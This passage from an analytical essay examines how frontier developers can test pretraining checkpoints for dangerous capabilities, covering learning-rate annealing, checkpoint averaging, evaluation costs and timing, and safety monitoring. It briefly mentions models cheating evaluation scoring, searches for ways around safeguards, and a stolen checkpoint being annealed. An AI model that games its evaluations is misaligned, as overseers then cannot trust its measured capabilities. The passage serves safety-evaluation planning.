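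Evidence from versions of a single model is mixed. On METR's chart, dprkay noticed that two unreleased Anthropic models have the same dates as public ones, and guessed that each pair were checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The models in each pair are only 1.6 to 1.7 index points apart, about three weeks of progress at the recent trend. If the guess is right, later training changed general ability very little. But the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished UK AISI's corporate network test twice as often as the older one.

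These two observations are compatible, because the index averages over many skills while a network attack fails if any essential step fails. A developer tracking its model's general improvement can probably rely on the slow trend between tests. It can't rely on that trend for a threshold that depends on completing one long attack, especially during post-training. For that, it would need more closely spaced tests or separate scores for the hardest steps.

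## Why can the last part of a run bring a large gain?

Near the end of pretraining, developers cut the learning rate to a small fraction of its peak, and the loss then falls further in days than it had in the preceding weeks. Benchmark scores also rise, though less sharply. A checkpoint saved before the cut is therefore weaker than the same model would be after a little more training at a low rate. Developers know when this gain will begin, unlike most jumps in capability, because they choose when to cut the rate.

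### Three common schedules

Most runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. It takes 1–5% of the updates, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The developer then usually follows one of three schedules. In these formulas, x is the share of the run completed since the warmup, and the rate is a fraction of its peak:

- Linear: rate = 1 − x
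- Cosine: rate = ½ × (1 + cos(πx))
- Warmup-stable-decay: rate = 1 until the decay starts, then 1 − y or 1 − √y, where y is the share of the decay completed

Many developers stop the cosine curve at a minimum m, typically 0.1, which changes the formula to m + (1 − m) × ½ × (1 + cos(πx)). The table shows the schedules for the example run, without the warmup or any minimum, and with a decay that starts on day 80.

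| Day | Linear | Cosine | Stable, then 1 − y | Stable, then 1 − √y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 25% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 85 | 15% | 5% | 75% | 50% |
| 90 | 10% | 2% | 50% | 29% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer using a cosine schedule must fix the length of the run in advance, because continuing past the end of the curve works poorly. With warmup-stable-decay, the developer can start the decay at any time, or go back to a checkpoint from before the decay and continue training. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 used this schedule. NVIDIA also used it, with the decay in the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish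 their schedules.

### Why a lower rate reduces the loss

The program estimates each gradient from one batch of text, so the gradient contains random error. At a high learning rate, this error keeps pushing the parameters away from the best values nearby.

The simplest case has a single parameter, whose distance from its best value is d. The loss above the minimum is ½hd², where h measures how steeply the loss curves. The true gradient is hd, and the batch adds a random error e with mean zero and variance s². With learning rate r, one update gives

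new d = d − r(hd + e) = (1 − rh)d − re

After many updates the average of d², called V here, stops changing. Squaring the equation and averaging gives

V = (1 − rh)²V + r²s²

Solving for V gives rs² ÷ (h(2 − rh)), which is about rs² ÷ 2h when rh is small. The excess loss is ½hV, so

excess loss ≈ rs² ÷ 4

The steepness h cancels out, so with many parameters the excess is the learning rate times the total noise variance, divided by four. Cutting the rate to a tenth removes nine tenths of the excess once the old jitter has died away.

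Using a low rate from the start would be slow because, in the same equation, each update multiplies the distance d by 1 − rh. Where the loss curves only gently, h is small, so a model with a low rate takes very long to approach the minimum. Training therefore starts with a high rate to cover the distance, then lowers it to remove the jitter.

Real networks depart from this picture in several ways:

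- A large model never settles around a fixed minimum. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare training to going down a slide while swinging from one wall to the other. The loss falls slowly along the slide, and annealing narrows the swings.
- The steepness and the noise change. In a 200-million-parameter model, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, found that the curvature of the loss rose about tenfold during the decay, while the gradients shrank.
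- Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. If noise makes up most of the gradient, the excess loss is then about rs ÷ 4. It is still proportional to the rate, but grows with the standard deviation of the noise instead of its variance.
- The loss responds late. Tissue and colleagues lowered the rate and then raised it again, and the loss kept falling for a while after the rate had turned.

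The main prediction still holds up well. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) annealed a 210-million-parameter model with learning-rate curves of several shapes, and perplexity closely followed the curve each time. Hu and colleagues also saw that the parameters of their 2.4-billion-parameter model moved a lot before the decay with little benefit to the loss, then moved less while the loss fell faster, as one would expect if most of the earlier movement was jitter.

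### How far the loss falls

Hu and colleagues popularized warmup-stable-decay in their 2024 work on small models. In models with 36 million parameters, the loss dropped abruptly once the decay began and ended at or below the loss of a run of the same length with a cosine schedule. Decaying over 10% of the tokens was enough, but 2.5% was too short.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) found the same sharp drop in a model of 210 million parameters. Learning-rate decays longer than about 20% of the run added little. In a run ten times as long as the shortest one in the paper, a decay over the last 5% nearly matched a cosine schedule, so the decay may need a minimum number of updates rather than a fixed share of the run. These results don't carry over to every kind of network, since the convolutional image model in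 *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) needed a decay over at least 35% of the run.

Tissue and colleagues fitted a formula to the whole loss curve:

loss = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates of all updates so far. S₂ measures how far the rate has fallen. In their version, every cut in the rate eventually adds 1,000 times its size to S₂, mostly within a few thousand updates, which explains the delay. For a model with 594 million parameters and a peak rate of 0.0002, they got L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.55 and C = 0.411. They fitted these numbers on runs of 20,000 updates, then used the formula to predict the loss of runs three times as long, under schedules not used in the fit. The average error was about 0.2%.

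For a run of 60,000 updates with a linear decay over the last 12,000, the formula gives a fall in loss of 0.036 in the third fifth, 0.021 in the fourth and 0.083 in the last. The last fifth brings about four times as much improvement as the fourth, and about nine tenths of its gain comes from annealing. In the example run, the last fifth would be days 80 to 100.

The size of the drop varies with the model. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that annealing improved the loss by a near-constant 2.45% across batch sizes and at different points in a single run. (Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right.) But *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) found that the gain depends on the mix of training data, so staff can't simply subtract 2.45% from the loss of any checkpoint saved at the peak rate. Models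 trained on little text got much worse at it under a constant learning rate, and annealing reversed a substantial part of that decline.

### How far benchmark scores rise

Few developers publish scores for the same model immediately before and after annealing. The closest evidence comes from averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints, which imitates annealing.

In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance merged checkpoints from models that had trained at a constant learning rate. Tian and colleagues at Ant Group did the same with Ling-mini, a 16-billion-parameter model, and also ran a real learning-rate decay for comparison. ByteDance's scores are on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while Ling-mini's are averages over several benchmarks.

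| Model and test | One checkpoint at the high rate | Average of recent checkpoints | After a real decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 13 billion parameters, HumanEval | 31.1 | 36.6 | No figure given |
| ByteDance, 100 billion parameters, HumanEval | 54.3 | 61.6 | No figure given |
| Ling-mini, mathematics | 55.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| Ling-mini, code | 61.7 | 64.4 | 64.9 |

NVIDIA saw similar gains in Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. Across 12 benchmarks, averages of recent checkpoints scored 2–4 points higher than single checkpoints while the learning rate was constant. The gap narrowed as the learning rate decayed and had almost closed by the end, presumably because the decay removed the same jitter that averaging removes.

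ByteDance's gains on HumanEval are about 0.25 and 0.3 in log-odds. If each doubling of effective compute adds one unit, the example run would gain 0.3 units between day 80 and day 98 at a constant rate. That is useful but modest progress, enough to lift a skill from 5% success to 7%. Long tasks gain more. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, adding 0.3 units to its accuracy per step raises its success on a 20-step task from 12% to 21%. On these figures, annealing alone would not take a dangerous skill from absent to present, but it could push a model over a threshold it is already close to.

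An average over benchmarks could hide a larger change in one skill. When Hägele and colleagues annealed a model with a billion parameters, its scores on general knowledge (MMLU) and on choosing sensible endings for short texts (HellaSwag) rose as the learning rate began to fall, but its scores on science questions (OpenBookQA) showed no clear benefit. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for hacking or biology.

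### Better data arrives at the same time

Developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining. NVIDIA switched Nemotron 3 Super to mostly high-quality sources after 80% of the tokens, exactly when the learning rate began to decay, so outsiders can't tell from its final scores how much each change contributed.

Hu and colleagues did separate the effect of better data from that of the decay. They took one checkpoint of their 2.4-billion-parameter model from before the decay and annealed it twice, once on ordinary pretraining text and once with high-quality data and question-and-answer material mixed in. Both versions then got the same fine-tuning. The better data raised the score on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) from 27.7 to 42.3 and on Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) from 40.0 to 52.6. The score on harder mathematics problems barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.4. In log-odds,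 the GSM8K gain is 0.65, about twice ByteDance's larger gain on HumanEval. In their 1.2-billion-parameter model, however, the GSM8K score fell slightly with the better data.

Adding a small amount of new data late in a run can raise scores. NVIDIA repeated the last 100 billion tokens of a 25-trillion-token run of a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, with new synthetic programming problems added. Scores on three coding benchmarks rose by 1–2 points. The repeated part was 0.4% of the run, equivalent to about 10 hours of the example run. If a developer adds a lot of code to its late mix, skills related to hacking could improve fastest while the learning rate decays, and the change in data could matter more than the decay itself.

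### What this does to a test schedule

A schedule spaced evenly in compute does not adjust for the decay. Under the old 2x rule, counted back from the last day of the example run, tests fall on days 50 and 100, and the whole decay happens between them. Testing every 10 days is better but still slow. Suppose the rate follows 1 − √y from day 80. The result for the day-80 checkpoint arrives on day 85, when half of the cut has already happened, and the result for the day-90 checkpoint arrives on day 95, when 87% has. Until day 95, three quarters of the way through the decay, the developer's latest result comes from a checkpoint that still has all its jitter.

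The jitter also makes estimates of effective compute too low, because the trend line behind them comes from smaller models whose learning rate has finished decaying. In the numbers from Tissue and colleagues, a checkpoint saved after 48,000 updates at the peak learning rate has a loss of 2.75. A run that included its own decay would reach that loss after about 25,000 updates in total. Staff would therefore estimate that the checkpoint had used only about half its actual compute, and a test required at every doubling could come a full doubling late.

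A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually, with no sudden drop at the end. But Hägele and colleagues confirmed that, at every point before the end of the run, the model performs worse than it could after the same amount of training. On day 50 of the example run, the rate would still be half its peak.

This also matters for security. A thief who stole a checkpoint from day 79 could anneal it for a small fraction of the cost of the original run, or get most of the benefit without any training by stealing several neighbouring checkpoints and averaging them.

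### Annealing a side branch

The most direct correction is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy on separate chips with a falling learning rate, and then test it. The main run continues at the high learning rate, and staff can discard the copy afterwards.

Tian and colleagues ran such branches from Ling-mini at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, each lasting 100 billion tokens. If the example run trains a trillion-parameter model, it processes about 170 billion tokens a day, so a branch of that length would take 14 hours on all its chips and cost about 1.2 million dollars. That might be too short, because if the 10% that Hu and colleagues found sufficient applies at this scale, a branch from day 50 would take about five days and cost 10 million dollars. NVIDIA estimated that four branches, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, would have used 16% of its pretraining compute.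 The same share of the example run would cost 32 million dollars.

Branches also delay detection. The 14-hour branch takes six days on a tenth of the chips. With a test every 10 days and an evaluation lag of five days, this raises the average detection delay from 10 days to 16.

There is good evidence that branches work. Hägele and colleagues trained models of 33 to 360 million parameters once each at a constant learning rate, annealed copies from three points in each run, and compared them with cosine runs trained from scratch to the same lengths. The losses matched almost perfectly, so a branch from day 50 should show how strong a complete 50-day run would have been. It doesn't show how strong the day-100 model will be, but staff can extrapolate from branches at days 25 and 50. The branch should use the same decay curve and late data as the real run, since Dremov and colleagues found that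 the shape of the curve changes the final perplexity, and better late data raised most of the benchmark scores that Hu and colleagues measured.

### Averaging recent checkpoints

Averaging is far cheaper. Suppose staff have four checkpoints, and the training between them changed the parameters by u₁, then u₂, then u₃. The average of the four is

first checkpoint + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

These are the parameters the model would have had if the learning rate had fallen in steps and the updates had stayed the same. Tian and colleagues show that staff can imitate any steadily falling curve, including 1 − √y, by weighting the checkpoints differently. The match is only approximate, because in a real decay the model would have computed each gradient from a different position, and the updates would have differed.

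For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA averaged checkpoints saved 25 billion tokens apart, over windows of up to 500 billion tokens. In proportion, the example run would need 20 checkpoints from its last two days. Storing all 20, at 2 terabytes each, costs about 800 dollars a month, and averaging them takes little computing.

Tian and colleagues compared averages with their five real branches and found similar benchmark scores at every point. ByteDance split a run at 1.4 trillion tokens, annealed one copy and kept the other at a constant rate. Averages of the constant-rate copy scored higher than the annealed copy at first and about the same later. Both teams were promoting the method. NVIDIA, which also uses it, found that averages beat a real decay over about 500 billion tokens but not over 1 or 1.5 trillion.

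For averaged models, loss is a worse guide than benchmark scores. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging reduced the loss, but not as much as actually decaying the learning rate. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the averaged model had a higher loss than the annealed one (0.697 against 0.675) but scored better on most benchmarks. Staff who use averages to decide when a test is due should therefore look at both loss and benchmark scores.

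Averages also make a more reliable subject for tests. Before the decay, a model does better on the text it has seen most recently, as Dremov and colleagues observed, so a score can depend on which data came last. In *MaP* (2025), the rank correlation between training progress and scores on a set of exam questions was 0.58 for single checkpoints and 0.85 for averages of four. (At 1, every later checkpoint would score higher than every earlier one.)

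Averaging checkpoints fails when they are too different. In *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024), a checkpoint from 2.2 trillion tokens into training scored 55% on C-Eval by itself, 57% when averaged with one from 1.98 trillion, and 25% when averaged with one from 0.22 trillion. ByteDance found that averaging widely spaced checkpoints also hurt early in training, when parameters were still changing fast. Averaging after the learning-rate decay may add little. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small gains, mostly in German, from several ways of averaging the last checkpoints.

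Another reason to test averages is that the released model may be one. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, and NVIDIA chose the final Nemotron 3 Ultra from a large set of averages with different windows and orderings, for its balance of knowledge, mathematics and code. In that case, a developer that runs its dangerous-capability tests on the last saved checkpoint tests a different model from the one it builds on.

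A checkpoint that staff fine-tune before testing may need less correction, because fine-tuning normally uses a low learning rate, which removes some of the jitter. ByteDance continued training from both an averaged checkpoint and a single one with a falling learning rate. The averaged checkpoint started slightly ahead, but the two ended up about equal. It is unclear whether the brief fine-tuning used for elicitation is long enough to have this effect.

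### Testing before and during the decay

The developer chooses when the decay starts, so it can plan tests around that date. In the example run, staff could average the checkpoints from days 74 and 75 and start a full test on day 75, which would give a result on day 80, just before the decay. If the averaged model is above a threshold, the developer can keep the learning rate constant, stop the run or strengthen security before the model improves further. A second test could start from the day 85 checkpoint, when the 1 − √y schedule has halved the learning rate, and a third could test the finished model.

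This would add the cost of two more full tests. The day-75 test would still miss any gain from the late data. To measure that gain too, staff could start a short branch on the planned late data mix around day 70 and test it in place of the average, which would cost another 1 to 10 million dollars. Only this correction combines the lower learning rate with the new data before the main run does.

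## What does it cost to test one checkpoint?

A serious test of one checkpoint for hacking skills costs roughly $100,000 in computing, about as much as one hour of the example run. A developer could afford dozens of these tests. Very long tasks, human review of the results and experiments with volunteers are much harder to fit into 100 days.

### Adding up the parts

Most of the computing goes on the model's own work, which depends on four numbers:

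cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Elicitation, grading, the computers on which the agents work, and staff come on top.

Suppose a test has 200 tasks, the model attempts each one 10 times, and an attempt takes 5 million tokens. That makes 2,000 attempts and 10 billion tokens. At 10 dollars per million tokens, the test costs 100,000 dollars, or 0.05% of the cost of the example run. Fifty such tests, one every two days, would cost 5 million dollars, or 2.5%.

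The price of 10 dollars per million tokens is a reasonable assumption. Training costs about 12 dollars per million tokens if the example run trains a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens for 200 million dollars. Running a finished model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, although chips usually work less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time. Customers pay similar amounts. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about 40,000 dollars on tests whose logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or 16 dollars per million.

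The same test costs more relative to training when the training run is cheaper. A run of 2e25 FLOP would cost 40 million dollars, and the test would cost 0.25% of that at the same price per token. For very small models, testing can cost more than training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, cites an estimate that running a standard set of benchmarks on every Pythia checkpoint might cost more than pretraining the models.

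### Fine-tuning, grading and staff

Fine-tuning a checkpoint before the test is fairly cheap. At 12 dollars per million tokens, training on a billion tokens of examples would cost 12,000 dollars. The 14-hour annealed side branch would add 1.2 million dollars, twelve times the cost of the test.

Trying several ways of eliciting a skill costs more than the fine-tuning, because each way needs its own attempts. *No Second Run* (2026) briefly fine-tuned a series of pretraining checkpoints on the same small set of instructions, varied the amount of fine-tuning by stage, scored the checkpoints under several test protocols and kept the best result.

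Running the 100,000-dollar test with four protocols would cost 400,000 dollars. A developer can avoid most of that by comparing the protocols on 20 tasks, for 40,000 dollars, and running only the best one on the full set. METR does something similar, choosing the agent's tools and settings on a small development set before it starts the main test.

Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer, as in most hacking exercises. When grading needs judgement, it can cost more than running the model's attempts. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the attempts cost about 8,000 dollars with OpenAI's o1 model. Grading them cost another 1,320 dollars with a small model as judge, and would have cost about 16,600 dollars with o1 as judge. Human experts are more expensive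 still. At 150 dollars an hour, a biologist who spent half an hour grading each of 2,000 answers would cost 150,000 dollars.

The agents' computers are a large part of the cost mainly when the task involves training models. In MLE-bench, also from OpenAI, agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions and get 24 hours on one GPU for each. One pass costs 5,500 dollars, and the GPUs account for about half of that.

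Staff time is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on the computing bill. Suppose each test takes three people two weeks, at 8,000 dollars per person per week. That adds 48,000 dollars per test, about half the price of the tokens. But 50 such tests would take 300 person-weeks, so the developer would need 21 people working full-time on testing throughout the example run.

### Longer tasks

Tokens per attempt can raise the cost more than any other factor. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. The table still assumes 200 tasks, 10 attempts and $10 per million tokens.

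| Tokens per attempt | One test | Share of the example run | 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $10,000 | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| 5 million | $100,000 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 50 million | $1 million | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1 billion | $20 million | 10% | 500% |

A developer could save money by capping the tokens per task, but a low cap can greatly understate what the model can do. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, one recent model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with a cap of 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only in attempts with more than 10 million tokens.

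The table probably overstates the cost of long tasks, because an agent rereads its own history at every step and providers charge much less for repeated text. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete the tasks they manage half the time for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as tasks have grown longer. At 150 dollars an hour, a person would cost 3,000 dollars for a 20-hour task such as UK AISI's corporate network attack, so the model would cost 90 dollars, and two thousand attempts would cost 180,000. UK AISI found that no model finished that attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 10 dollars per million tokens, that budget comes to 300 dollars per attempt, or 600,000 for two thousand attempts. But Redwood's estimate is for tasks the model can often complete, and a checkpoint that keeps failing will cost more.

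In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a set of long programming tests, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for 251 dollars, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A single attempt at one of the largest tasks cost 2,600 dollars, about a quarter of the 10,000 dollars that a billion tokens would cost at 10 dollars per million.

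A developer also can't work out the budget for testing its next model from the bill for the last one. On MirrorCode, the bill tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 but fell by two thirds from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

### What published tests have cost

| Test | What one run covers | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | Median $163 |
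| GAIA | Questions for a general-purpose assistant | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, one attempt each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 papers, with grading | About $9,500 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open mathematics problems, one attempt each | Roughly $20,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | About $40,000 |

The SWE-bench figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which also reports that the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to 32 dollars, depending on the model and the software around it. *EarlyEval* (2026) estimates that one pass costs several hundred dollars for recent frontier models. Kapoor and Stroebl spent 40,000 dollars on 21,730 attempts, or less than two dollars each. Those attempts used 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 each, which is a fortieth of the number in the worked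 example. Most public benchmarks are therefore far cheaper and much less demanding than a test of long attacks.

Spending more doesn't reliably produce a higher score. On the GAIA benchmark, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. A developer that picks the wrong software for its agent can pay more and still underestimate its model.

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark is the best-documented case of expensive attempts. It has 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model must submit a proof that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) set a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the problems, and four other models solved none.

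Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. These raised the total to over 220,000 dollars, eleven times the cost of the official run, and the number of solved problems from two to five. The repeats also show how much the price of one success can vary:

- Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for between 47 and 271 dollars.
- It solved problem 1 in two attempts out of four, for 405 dollars in one and 1,384 in the other.
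- It solved problem 548 in one attempt out of three, for 363 dollars.
- Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 problems, produced nothing.

When spending on each attempt is capped, failed attempts cost the most. The two official solutions cost 218 and 247 dollars, while the other 66 attempts ran until they had spent their whole budget. Testing an early checkpoint for dangerous capabilities would follow the same pattern, and the developer would pay the full price to confirm that a weak model can't do the tasks. EarlyEval uses a program that predicts from the first steps whether an attempt will succeed and stops it when the answer seems clear. On three agent benchmarks, this saved a substantial number of steps and tokens while keeping each agent's success rate about the same. Stopping early is riskier in tests for dangerous skills, because the rare attempt that recovers from a bad start may be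 the one that shows the model has the skill.

When Epoch AI tested Astra before its release, OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at 300 dollars had spent 545 to 572. They corrected the scores afterwards, and one solution no longer counted. A developer testing its own checkpoints would do better to set the limit in tokens, which don't depend on prices.

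A single task can cost as much as a whole benchmark. METR asked six models to speed up an already highly optimised training program and let them spend up to 10,000 dollars, according to The Decoder.

### What developers say they spend

Frontier developers don't publish how much computing their dangerous-capability tests use, but a smaller developer, the French laboratory Kyutai, has published a breakdown for its speech model Moshi. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) attributes 90% of the computing to training, 2.8% to checking the loss on held-out data and 7.2% to evaluation. These shares cover all the experiments behind the model. Training the final models took less than 4% of the computing, less than evaluation did. The loss checks and evaluation together would have taken a single GPU more than 35 years. Kyutai's tests measured the model's quality rather than its dangers,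 but the 7.2% share suggests that developers already accept using well over 2.5% of their computing for testing.

OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips, on automated searches for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. If an H100 does the work of three A100s, that is about 580,000 dollars at the example run's prices, or the compute the run uses in seven hours. These searches tested the safeguards rather than the model's skills, but they show how much a company will spend on a single question shortly before a release.

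Monitoring costs more than testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, meaning the computing used to run the model. If reinforcement learning with tools used $50 million of inference in a run, monitoring it would cost $10 million, as much as 100 of the hacking tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the percentage into dollars.

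OpenAI also requires this monitoring for every evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which would raise the cost of the 100,000-dollar test to about 120,000 dollars.

### Time is harder to buy

A developer can shorten a test by running attempts in parallel. Kapoor and Stroebl cut their testing time from weeks to hours by spreading the attempts over hundreds of virtual machines. If each of the 2,000 attempts in the worked example takes 12 hours, running 200 at once takes five days and uses about 330 GPUs, 1% of the number that train the model. Running all 2,000 at once takes 12 hours and uses about 3,300 GPUs.

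More hardware than that gains nothing, because the steps within an attempt have to happen in order. The evaluation lag is therefore at least

set-up time + longest attempt + time to review the results

With a day of set-up, 12-hour attempts and three days of review, testing a checkpoint takes at least four and a half days. With Epoch AI's 72-hour limit for Erdős problems, it takes at least a week. MirrorCode allows seven days per attempt for its leaderboard, which raises the minimum to 11 days, longer than the 10-day interval between tests in the earlier schedule. A model worked on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks for 19 days, almost a fifth of the length of the example run.

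Staff time accounts for most of the remaining cost. For its time-horizon measurements, METR first sets up access to the model, debugs it and tunes the agent. It then launches six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these should finish in about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and staff restart some of the runs. Programs and people then look for attempts in which the model cheated the scoring, and several reviewers check each suspicious case. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

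Some of this would go faster inside a company that tests a new checkpoint of the same model every week, because the testers would already have access and working tools. Reviewing the results would take just as long, unless the developer trusts another model to do it.

Security measures also delay testing. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. As of 18 August 2026, a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments, although OpenAI gave safety work priority. OpenAI's monitoring system can also interrupt a test, and hacking tests are likely to trigger it. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

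### A test that needs a laboratory

The slowest published test, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), measured whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. It recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet and the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The others could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a secure biology laboratory, where participants worked alone on five tasks such as growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

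The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. The group with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

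The trial was expensive and still too small. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger group would have helped, but it would have needed more bench space and supervision.

Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed 25 dollars an hour, their pay would come to about 570,000 dollars, which is under 0.3% of the cost of the example run. The laboratory, materials and staff would add to that. A frontier developer could afford to repeat the trial but would not have enough time. A trial that began with the day-30 checkpoint would finish its laboratory work around day 88, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session.

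Participants also got new models during the trial, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. To test a single checkpoint, a developer would have to keep every participant on it while training continued.

### Which tests fit which checkpoints

The costs below use the example run's prices. The first row is based on 2,000 questions at 10,000 tokens each. The second is based on 2,000 attempts of the average length that Kapoor and Stroebl recorded. The fourth is based on 20 tasks with three attempts each, at a billion tokens per attempt.

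| Test | Cost per checkpoint | Time to a result | Number of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and questions that a program can grade | About $200 | Hours | Every one that staff keep |
| Short agent tasks | About $2,300 | About a day | Every one that staff keep |
| Hacking tasks at 5 million tokens per attempt | $100,000 plus staff | About 5 days to 2 weeks | Five to ten |
| Week-long agent tasks | Up to $600,000 plus staff | 1 to 3 weeks | Two or three |
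| Laboratory trial with volunteers | More than $570,000 | At least 8 weeks | One |

Running both cheap tests every day would cost about $250,000 over the whole run, or 0.13%, if programs do the grading and staff look only at unusual results. Developers can shrink question sets much further. Researchers have cut MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Developers can cut agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 before the ranking of models starts to change. A test of a single checkpoint also needs enough tasks to give a reliable score.

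Reviewers' time limits the number of hacking tests more than computing does. Ten tests would cost 1 million dollars in tokens, half a per cent of the cost of the run, but each needs three people for two weeks, so together they would occupy four or five people throughout the run. Automating the review would therefore allow more tests than cheaper tokens would, but it would also remove the people who catch broken tasks and cheating.

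A laboratory trial takes too long to show when a model crosses a threshold during training, so its best use is to calibrate the cheaper tests. If volunteers gain little from a model that answers virology questions better than experts do, as happened in 2025, the developer learns how much to discount later checkpoints' scores on such questions, until models or their users improve enough to need another trial.

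## Should training stop while a checkpoint is being tested?

The example run uses 1e24 FLOP a day, so if training continues during a seven-day test, the run uses another 7e24 FLOP before the result arrives. That adds 14% to the compute used to reach a checkpoint saved on day 50, and about 8% for one saved on day 90.

Training from day 50 to day 57 adds 14% more compute, or 0.19 of a doubling. Under the log-odds formula, a dangerous skill with a 5% success rate on day 50 would reach 6% by day 57 if each doubling adds one unit, or 7% if each doubling adds two. Few developers would halt a run for that. But the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested could imply about nine units per doubling, which would raise the success rate to 22%. Gains that fast probably come from reinforcement learning, so the argument for stopping is stronger in post-training than in most of pretraining.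 The main exception in pretraining is the end, when the learning rate falls.

### How long recent tests took

The published durations that miclchen collected suggest that seven days is fairly short. The table applies some of these durations to the example run.

| Test | Time taken | Compute added after day 50 | Idle hardware if the run stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4.5 | 7 days | 14% | $14 million |
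| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 days | 16% | $16 million |
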